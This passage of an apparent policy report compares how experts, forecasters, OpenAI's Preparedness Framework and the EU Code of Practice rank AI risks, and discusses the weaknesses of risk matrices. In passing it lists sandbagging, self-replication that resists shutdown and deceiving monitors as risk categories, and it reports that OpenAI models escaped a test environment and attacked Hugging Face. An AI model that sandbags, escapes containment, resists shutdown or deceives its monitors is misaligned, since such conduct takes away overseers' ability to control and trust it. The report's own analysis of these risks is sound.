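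The survey did not settle this, and the answer will matter more as AI spreads. Once nearly every fraudster uses AI for something, almost all harm from fraud will count as "involving AI", even if AI has made fraud only slightly worse. Researchers could check how much this affects the ratings by asking the same experts how likely each kind of catastrophe is from all causes. If the two sets of figures were nearly equal, the survey would be measuring the overall danger, not how much AI adds to it.

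### How much mitigation would help

Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks. With these mitigations, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, leaving both at 12%. It fell by about 7 points for power centralisation, to 11%. They also estimated 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm. The estimate for misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values, was lower at 9%, down from about 17%. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, near the bottom of the list, and no risk fell below 5%.

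These figures are too close together to give a fund much reason to worry more about social disruption, even though some of the priority risks seem reducible while inequality and centralised power remain. The business-as-usual intervals for the five most severe risks are 9 to 13 percentage points wide, so a difference between 11% and 9% means little.

The size of the falls is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the highest risks fell furthest: experts may find them easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or they may have started higher and so had further to fall. The higher starting point explains much of the difference between dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, whose probabilities fell by 10 and 7 points, or about 44% and 39% of their original values. It doesn't explain the fall for competitive dynamics, which was almost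 60%.

The experts had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic mitigations" were. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people on a number with no clear meaning. One expert who rated power centralisation assumed that the measures would "target safety, not competition", and added that antitrust law moves slowly. Another argued that centralisation persists because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that competition policy and labour protections may be needed for problems of this kind. An expert who had those policies in mind might have expected a larger fall. So power centralisation may have seemed hard to mitigate in this survey partly because AI specialists think of other remedies first.

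Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether any particular measure would work or what it would cost. Both applicants to the charitable fund could cite the survey to support their proposals, but the fund still wouldn't know which grant would prevent more harm.

### A different question and a different order

The researchers also showed all 24 risks to every expert and asked each to choose up to three that worried them most over the next five years. The five most popular choices were:

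| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Experts picked weapons and cyberattacks most often, but nearly three quarters of them left it out of their top three. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of experts would have picked each risk on average, so they chose weapons and cyberattacks only about twice as often as chance would predict.

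This list includes disinformation and loss of consensus reality but not competitive dynamics or false information, which were both among the five most severe risks. Loss of consensus reality is among the least understood risks, yet as many experts chose it as chose dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues report the largest contrast for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth on severity.

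They suggest that experts may have chosen vivid risks from outside their own field, or may have cared about something that the severity scale doesn't capture. The written comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert chose loss of human agency because it was likely to be neglected, and because the next five years might be the last good chance to prevent the worst outcomes, even if those came later. Another put privacy first because a failure there would make fraud and manipulation easier. A third was most concerned about the combined effects of several risks. These are all sensible reasons to prioritize a risk, but none of them would raise its severity rating.

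How the list divides the risks also affects which ones come first. An expert who fears that people will stop agreeing on facts could choose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or false information, so votes for that concern can be split among three entries. Between 22% and 44% of the panel chose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both, depending on how many picked both. Biological weapons, nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, however, all share one entry. If the researchers had listed cyberattacks separately and merged disinformation with loss of consensus reality, weapons might easily have lost first place.

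Overlap between risks also makes the severity ranking harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe may therefore be largely the same risk. Competitive dynamics overlaps with almost every other risk, because a race does harm by making other failures more likely.

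### Specialists rating their own subjects

The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Eighty-four experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and 66 of inequality and employment. Comparing two risks therefore partly means comparing two groups of people, who may use the scale differently. When environmental harm and weapons both score 12%, we can't tell whether the risks are equally grave or the smaller group is more pessimistic.

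The panel may also be more worried than other people who know about AI. Saeri and colleagues contacted 826 experts directly or through nominations by colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panelists joined through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Almost four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its risks professionally, and more likely to volunteer for a long questionnaire about them. If this self-selection made all the panelists equally pessimistic, the figures would be too high but their order would not change. The order could be wrong if weapons specialists, for example, overstate the risks in their field more than employment specialists do.

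The researchers chose specialists anyway because, they argue, general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between risks, but a weaker one of the absolute figures. The researchers still use those figures when they say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. One of the guidelines they cite for this covers American dams, whose engineers can inspect the structure and consult records of earlier failures.

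### Gradual and unprecedented risks

The severity scale suits some risks better than others. It is easier to picture an attack that kills a million people than to say when a slow loss of workers' bargaining power becomes catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have systematically influenced the ratings. The time limit also disadvantages slow risks. They chose five years because a shorter period would have tied experts too closely to current systems and a longer one would have added a lot of uncertainty. But if an accumulative risk takes twenty years to do its worst, the harm it does after 2030 would count little toward its rating. Gradual disempowerment could therefore rank low here even if it were the most likely and most harmful of the 24 risks.

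Some features of the scale favour social disruption instead. Damage to a national economy can easily pass $100 billion long before it is as bad as a million deaths. The net effect is unclear, so we can't correct the ranking just by moving the gradual risks up a few places.

None of the survey's ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems themselves, so experts had to adapt the column on human rights, and several said their answers reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts for this reason and caution that its low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant. They note that the survey probably also undercounts harm to animals.

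The surveyed experts readily agreed that ordinary users and the public were highly vulnerable to nearly every risk, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bore most of the responsibility for addressing these risks. They also mostly expected at least substantial harm. But they disagreed sharply on how many of their 100 points to give to catastrophe. Averages hide this disagreement, because a mean of 20% could come from a panel where everyone says 20% or from one where half say 40% and half say zero. The comments on misalignment suggest a panel closer to the second kind. Some experts thought that current AI systems had no goals of their own, while others saw a serious chance of catastrophe even after mitigation.

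The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases give people a common starting point. The first four include both priority risks and forms of social disruption. The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest average chance of catastrophe, and it was also among the risks they disagreed about most. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons, and Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

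### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events across subjects. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both groups estimated the chances of various global disasters and tried to persuade each other. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century.

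They report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone is 60 times the top of that range. Much of the gap comes from how each group defined a catastrophe, though. The tournament forecasters estimated the chance of about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi experts could count a financial loss of $100 billion. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much more pessimistic the Delphi experts would be than superforecasters if both answered the same question.

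Saeri and colleagues reply that their panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on public forecasting platforms. This is reassuring about the general scale, but a factor of ten below 21% is 2.1%, and a fund might well make different decisions at those two figures.

There are good arguments for trusting either group. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a few months or years, so their record is weaker evidence of how well they judge events that have never happened. Specialists know how the technology works and what has gone wrong in tests, but most have never had their forecasts scored, and they chose the field partly because of what they already believed. There is no record of past AI catastrophes that could show which group is better calibrated.

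This dispute wouldn't change a ranking if superforecasters lowered every estimate by the same factor. Dividing every estimate by ten, for example, would leave weapons and cyberattacks at 2.1%, still above false information at 1.3%. But forecasters who rely heavily on precedent might cut their estimates for misalignment far more than their estimates for cyberattacks, which happen every day. That would move well-understood risks up the list and unprecedented ones down. We can't tell from the tournament whether forecasters would do this, because it took place before the list of 24 risks existed.

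### What economists were asked

Economists know more about jobs and growth than most AI specialists do, but surveys have generally asked them to assess AI's economic effects, not to compare those effects with weapons or loss of control. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) examined why experts' forecasts differed. A person might expect little disruption because they think AI will improve slowly, or because they think the economy will cope even if AI improves quickly. A statistical breakdown of the variation in forecasts showed that it came mainly from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how quickly AI would progress.

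Uncertainty about social disruption may not clear up as AI improves, because two economists could watch the same system pass every test and still disagree about whether it will put people out of work. A test of whether a model can break into a network doesn't show how much damage attackers will do, but it does measure one of the steps that experts argue about.

The economists' reasons also show how a lack of precedent can lead to opposite conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which covers the same survey, reports that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% a year or more because none ever had. They also expected shortages of energy and chips to hold AI back. Others thought rapid AI progress made extreme outcomes possible, including existential risks. Historical experience supports the cautious forecast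 only if AI resembles earlier technologies, which is disputed.

Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public supported both these and broader measures, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The Delphi panel contained only experts, so its ranking does not directly show which risks the public would put first.

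The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, regularly polls leading economists. In its *AI and Growth*, 46% of the American panel agreed that AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. European economists gave almost the same answers. We can't infer from the poll where economists would place unemployment on a list of risks. Average income can grow while many people lose their jobs, so an economist could agree with the statement and still expect mass unemployment.

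Financial commentators worry that AI could disrupt financial markets, a risk the Delphi experts had no chance to rate. Duncan Weldon's column for the Clark Center, *AI Risks* (2026), describes how investors' fears have changed. At first they feared that AI wouldn't work well enough to repay what companies had spent on it. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked too well, and the shares of software firms fell sharply. By September their main concern was that AI companies were overvalued, that too much of the market depended on them, and that some of them were financing one another through circular deals.

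None of the 24 definitions mentions a crash in AI investment. Yet the largest technology companies are on course to invest around $800 billion in 2026, according to Weldon, and losing an eighth of that would reach the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. Weldon also quotes a more relaxed view from Goldman Sachs, whose analysts expect AI investment to reach 2.8% of American GDP in 2028, within the range of 2% to 5% at which earlier technology booms peaked. Railways and the internet both produced such booms, so a crash has clearer precedents than most of the risks the Delphi experts rated.

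## Why do developers and regulators put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first?

Developers and regulators prioritise risks that they can test for in a single model before its release, and social disruption rarely shows up in such a test. The experts in the Delphi study rated power centralisation about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, but AI companies and regulators treat it very differently. OpenAI, for example, has described how good at hacking a model would have to be before the company halted the model's development to work on safeguards. It has set no such limit for a model that might centralise power.

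### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model needs extra safeguards before its release, or even before its development can be completed. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tests its frontier models for three Tracked Categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

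Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat reaches the High threshold, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

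OpenAI requires a risk to meet five criteria before it can become a Tracked Category. OpenAI does not apply these criteria to social disruption as a whole, but this table gives our rough verdicts on how mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment would fare against them.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons | Mass unemployment | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
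| Measurable | Tests of a model that closely track the potential for the harm | Roughly | No | No |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools could not produce without frontier AI | Yes, for novices | Depends on the description | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to remedy | Yes | Usually not | Possibly |

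OpenAI's plausibility criterion is easy to meet because it requires a causal path, which need not be probable. Kulveit and colleagues have described a causal path for both risks.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is hard to apply. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a recession that cut output by 1% would cost about $300 billion and pass the threshold. But automation might not cut output. If workers lose $300 billion in wages and the owners of AI systems gain $300 billion in profits, it isn't clear whether OpenAI would count the lost wages as economic damage. Gradual disempowerment could also begin while the economy was growing, and not meet the definition until it was far advanced.

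Whether a risk is net new depends on how specifically someone describes it. Mass unemployment alone is not net new, because it occurred during the Great Depression, long before AI, but mass unemployment in a booming economy would be. Biological weapons also need the more specific description, since governments have been able to make them for decades and the new risk is that a novice could.

Gradual harm can meet OpenAI's criterion about speed if it can't be remedied. Mass unemployment usually doesn't meet the criterion, because governments can pay benefits to unemployed people and help them retrain. Gradual disempowerment might meet it, since Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

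Testing a model can't measure social disruption such as job losses, because the harm depends on how employers use the model. Suppose a test shows that a model can do 80% of an accountant's tasks. Firms in one country might dismiss half their accountants, while accountants in another take on more clients, yet the model's score would be the same in both. For biological weapons, OpenAI can at least match its tests to the stages of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the pathogen.

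### How strictly does OpenAI apply them?

OpenAI makes self-improvement a Tracked Category even though its connection to severe harm is uncertain. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical threshold is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Both criteria measure the speed of research, and OpenAI describes the harmful consequences of such an acceleration as "hard-to-predict".

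OpenAI therefore accepts a proxy for this risk. It could also have looked for a proxy for mass unemployment, such as the share of an occupation's work that a model completes without help. Control over the risk may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it isn't one of the five criteria. Faster AI research would happen inside OpenAI, where managers could notice and stop it, whereas job losses would happen at thousands of other firms.

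OpenAI is also looking for indirect ways to measure loss of control. On 30 November 2026, it called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, but acknowledged that such a score doesn't guarantee that people can control a system.

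Less mature threats go into the Research Categories. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these, and to publish summaries of its findings where it can. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or behaving differently in a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, spread and resist shutdown
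- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The first four of OpenAI's five categories are mainly components of loss of control, and none of the five concerns social harm. The lack of a good test can't explain that omission, because OpenAI created these categories partly for risks that it can't yet measure rigorously. Gradual disempowerment seems to fit that description. OpenAI doesn't explain why it is absent, but its remarks about persuasion suggest that it sees such problems as ones for society as a whole to address.

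OpenAI's Tracked Categories are not a ranking by severity. They include chemical weapons but no longer include nuclear weapons, which OpenAI tracked in 2023 and demoted in 2025 because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the materials are very hard to obtain.

### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It planned a workstream on "unknown unknowns", in which staff would follow new research and watch for unexpected misuse, then decide whether to add categories.

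The 2025 version has no such workstream, and its list of changes doesn't mention the removal. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. The Research Categories partly replace the workstream, since OpenAI can place immature risks there, but someone has to identify a risk first.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to bring together its safeguards for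 monitoring, alignment and security, but did not mention social disruption.

OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It used the 2025 rules, which it had expected to update before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, but the company does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

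The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

### The two routes in the EU Code

European regulators have left more room to consider social harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which EU law defines as large-scale risks specific to such models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out steps that providers can follow to show that they comply.

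Signatories must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power, so signatories must at least consider most of what this report calls social disruption.

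Next, the provider decides which possible risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on those models. Speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic but are not essential. A slow and reversible harm could therefore qualify under the Code, whereas OpenAI would not track it.

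Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers of danger for the four specified risks, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Even if nobody knows how to test for such a risk, they must still describe scenarios, estimate probability and severity (a word such as "moderate" is enough), and explain why the risk is acceptable.

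In one of the Code's recitals, the opening statements that guide its interpretation, Samwald and colleagues also give the precautionary principle an important role where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. When signatories look for systemic risks, they should extrapolate from how quickly people are adopting models and how research is progressing. This guidance is useful for social disruption, which depends heavily on adoption, but it covers only which risks to look for, not how much doubt is enough to delay a release.

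In 2025, civil-society groups objected to the tiering because it left many risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, largely to providers' judgement. Samwald and colleagues say they chose the four specified risks by considering the nature and sources of each risk, and also international approaches, which the AI Act requires them to take into account.

The objection is somewhat persuasive, because a provider could easily conclude that social disruption is real but does not come from its own model. Suppose ten equally popular models together put 5% of workers out of a job. Each provider is responsible for half a percentage point, which it might call acceptable. If one provider withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other nine, and hardly any jobs would be saved. Under the Code, providers assess the risks that stem from a particular model, so all ten could do this honestly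 and still miss the total.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers, can challenge their judgements. Providers must explain to it how they searched for systemic risks, and they must take account of relevant information it publishes. If the Office published evidence that AI was concentrating economic power, a signatory would have to consider that evidence but would still make the first judgement itself.

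Several organisations have put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first, but they have not done so independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on a framework by Meta. The EU Code took existing international lists into account, and OpenAI has since adopted the Code's four specified risks to meet its legal obligations.

### Harm that comes in small pieces

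OpenAI explains how it meets these obligations in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced on 28 May as a supplement to the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers both the EU Code and SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These figures follow the Californian law, since the AI Act's definition contains none.

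Accumulative harm can be much larger without meeting this test. If fraudsters used AI to steal $500 from each of 10 million people in separate scams, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no one theft would come near the threshold. One hack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property would pass it. A medical chatbot could contribute to one death in each of 1,000 hospitals without any incident killing more than 50 people. A lawyer might argue that one gang's scams were a single incident, but it would be much harder to argue that about a decade of falling wages, and lost wages may not count as property anyway.

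OpenAI's definition "includes" such incidents, so other foreseeable and material risks of severe harm could also qualify. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident either. Its threshold for severe harm is higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, but OpenAI could in principle count many small events together to reach it.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to focus on single incidents. An incident has a date, and investigators can usually find out which model was involved, so a company knows when it must report something. But governments do regulate accumulative harm in other fields. They limit the average level of soot in the air over a year, even though nobody can say which car caused a particular death. They can do this because instruments measure soot and doctors know roughly how many deaths it causes. Nothing equivalent exists for harm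 to shared facts or the distribution of power, so dropping the single-incident rule would not by itself make these harms easy to regulate.

### Manipulation as a test case

Manipulation falls between the priority risks and social disruption. People can use it deliberately, as they use weapons, but much of the damage would come from the gradual loss of shared facts. OpenAI and the drafters of the EU Code have classified it in four ways since 2023:

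| Document | Status of manipulation or persuasion | Levels of danger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Tracked category | Four, from low to critical |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Outside the framework | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Specified systemic risk | Signatories must define measurable tiers |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Systemic risk | None yet |

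In 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework covers.

OpenAI's 2023 risk levels for persuasion show why this risk is hard to measure. A model was rated medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, high if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it seems to have passed the medium level. But there is no agreed test for whether a model matches a country-wide change agent.

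When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's own, narrower explanation was that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but measurability is a likely candidate. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, but they can't say how far opinions must move before thousands of people die or a democracy fails. The large effects in the 2026 experiments had also mostly worn off months later.

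The need for a societal solution is a weaker reason to give a risk lower priority. OpenAI tracks biological risk even though a society also needs vaccines, hospitals and disease monitoring to survive a biological attack. It also commits to supporting pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical threshold for biology.

In 2025 OpenAI removed the threshold at which it would hold back a model for being too persuasive, but it still works on persuasion in other ways. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning, investigates influence operations, and has supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It also sets rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026 that the revised rules emphasise honesty and helping users to make their own decisions,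 and that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't fully follow them.

By 2026 the EU Code had led OpenAI to address harmful manipulation again. OpenAI now lists it as a systemic risk, but describes its approach as exploratory and gives no risk tiers for it. This suggests that regulators can demand a measurable scale before anyone knows how to build a good one. The missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the published document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI must show the AI Office.

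OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Suppose a propagandist runs a thousand fake accounts, each posting mild and ordinary opinions. A tester who read any one post would see nothing wrong, but an investigator with usage records could see that one customer had written them all. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't justify dropping the tests, because monitoring starts after the model is already in use and doesn't help if the propagandist runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Signatories of the EU Code are supposed to both test and monitor.

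Even the EU's category covers only part of the danger. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which leaves out harm that nobody planned. For example, people might lose track of the facts because the internet had filled up with careless AI-generated text, or because everyone relied on the same mistaken chatbot. A provider would have to identify that problem by the other route, as a risk to society or democratic processes.

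### Should a risk have to be testable?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the five criteria as part of "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". But only severity is about how much a risk matters. The others are mostly about whether OpenAI can test for the risk, whether AI makes a difference to it, and whether there would be time to respond. These criteria are sensible for designing a safety test, but the resulting list is misleading if people treat it as a ranking of dangers.

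The list also affects which risks people will be able to measure later. OpenAI has promised to improve its tests for sandbagging and autonomous replication, so those risks may qualify as Tracked Categories in a few years. It has made no such promise about gradual disempowerment, even though Kulveit and colleagues have suggested ways to track it. Gradual disempowerment will therefore probably fail the measurability criterion at the next review.

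The best argument for prioritising measurable risks is that a rule can't be enforced unless someone can test whether it has been broken. If a law forbade companies to release models that "seriously disrupt society", every company would claim to comply. A regulator couldn't prove otherwise before the release, and could afterwards blame whichever company it disliked for a rise in unemployment. The cybersecurity threshold, by contrast, has already changed what OpenAI does. Once the company decided in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required its strictest security for work on the model and left many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

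OpenAI's thresholds also involve judgement, which makes the contrast with social disruption less sharp. The company weighs test results alongside expert opinion and other evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A regulator can also enforce a duty to investigate a harm that it can't measure. Under the EU Code, the AI Office can check whether a provider looked for risks to economic security, described scenarios and gave reasons for its conclusion. But providers could meet this duty by copying the same few vague paragraphs into every report.

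Others argue that AI developers are the wrong people to manage social change. This argument is convincing for remedies. OpenAI can't pay unemployment benefits, break up a monopoly or rewrite election law, and few people would want it to decide how many jobs a country should lose. It would also have a conflict of interest in judging power centralisation, because it stands to gain from it. Governments already have labour ministries, competition authorities and election regulators whose powers don't depend on an AI company's safety framework, so society still has some protection when the Preparedness Framework leaves out social disruption.

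The argument is much weaker when applied to information. A labour ministry can see last month's unemployment rate, but OpenAI knows which tasks its next model can do and how businesses use the current one, and it could share this without taking responsibility for the labour market. Signatories of the EU Code must already estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier, but only for risks that have tiers. They must therefore forecast when their models might become much better at hacking, but not when the models might be able to do most of an accountant's job.

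## Can risks be ranked by expected harm when one estimate is much weaker than the other?

An AI developer can leave a risk off its list because nobody knows how to test for it, but a fund with applicants working on both well-understood and poorly understood risks has to compare them. The standard method is to rank risks by expected harm, which is probability times severity. This works even if one estimate is much weaker than the other, but the order may then depend on what the fund believed before it saw either estimate.

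### Risk matrices

Many organisations simplify the multiplication of probability by severity with a risk matrix, a grid with levels of probability along one side and severity along the other. An analyst finds the row and column for each risk and reads its priority from the cell where they meet. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that these grids are used for risks as varied as terrorism and highway construction, and that national and international standards have encouraged their use. But little research has checked whether they improve decisions.

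A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the worst possible harm is 1,000 deaths, and a simple matrix splits probability at 50% and harm at 500 deaths. A risk below both lines is low priority, a risk above both is high, and any other risk is medium.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Priority in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 350 | 140 | Low |
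| Y | 70% | 50 | 35 | Medium |
| Z | 10% | 650 | 65 | Medium |

The matrix ranks X last, although X's expected harm is more than twice that of Y or Z. A random ranking would probably do better. The matrix fails here because the more probable risks are also milder. Cox showed that a matrix can be worse than a random ranking when probability and severity are negatively correlated in this way, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) works through the result. Cybercrime has the same pattern, since small frauds happen every day and attacks that black out a city are very rare.

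Matrices also put very different risks in the same cell. The top severity level in the Delphi study, for example, starts at a million deaths. A disaster that killed a million people and one that killed all 8 billion would share a cell if they were equally likely, even though the second would have 8,000 times the expected harm. The risk consultant Julian Talbot summarizes Cox as concluding that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

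Using the actual numbers instead of levels removes these errors. But it doesn't help with the fund's main difficulty, because a column of exact products doesn't show which come from good evidence and which from guesses.

### When uncertainty about a probability makes no difference

Suppose a disaster would kill 1,000 people, and its probability is known to be 10%. Its expected harm is 100 deaths. Suppose a second disaster would also kill 1,000 people, but its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Its expected harm is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 190), which is also 100 deaths. In general, if the severity h is fixed and the probability p is uncertain, expected harm is h times the average of p, however widely p could vary around that average.

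Someone who cares only about expected harm should therefore rank the two disasters equally, without moving the less certain one up or down because of its uncertainty. People who find this unacceptable can use a decision rule that doesn't require a single probability for each disaster, but then they are no longer ranking by expected harm.

Expected harm is higher if probability and severity rise together. Suppose the disaster is equally likely to have a 1% chance of killing 200 people or a 19% chance of killing 1,800. The average probability is still 10% and the average severity is still 1,000 deaths, but expected harm is now (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 342), or 172 deaths. AI risks may well be like this, since a more capable model could make an attack both more likely to succeed and more destructive.

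All of this assumes that the fund knows the average. In practice it has only an estimate and must decide how far to trust it.

### Weak estimates and the optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated, because an estimate that happens to be too high is more likely to come top. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option therefore turns out worse than estimated, on average, even if the estimates across all the options are right on average.

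The article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with a typical error of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so anyone who takes it at face value should expect to overestimate that option by 0.85. The gap grows with the number of options and would be about 1.95 for 24, the number of risks in the Delphi study. It is smaller when the true values are far apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures, because errors are then less likely to change which option comes first.

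The curse is worse when some estimates are much weaker than others. Imagine 20 risks that all have a true value of zero. Researchers have studied ten of them well, with a typical error of 0.5, and the other ten badly, with a typical error of 2. The highest estimate will average about 3 and will come from the badly studied group about 98% of the time. A fund that always backed the risk with the highest estimate would nearly always choose a poorly understood one, even though all 20 are equally bad.

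Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", starts with a prior, a view of how large such values usually are, formed before seeing the estimate for a particular option. The analyst then moves each estimate towards the prior, and moves weak estimates further than strong ones. Most people do something similar when they are less impressed by a restaurant's single five-star review, which could easily be luck, than by an average of 4.6 from 2,000 reviews. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that, after the adjustment, a smaller but more accurate estimate can rank above a large and noisy one.

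This is the best argument for ranking social disruption below a priority risk with a similar estimate, but it doesn't justify ignoring social disruption. A weak estimate that social disruption would do almost no harm should also move towards the prior, which would raise the estimate.

### Wide uncertainty and the dismal theorem

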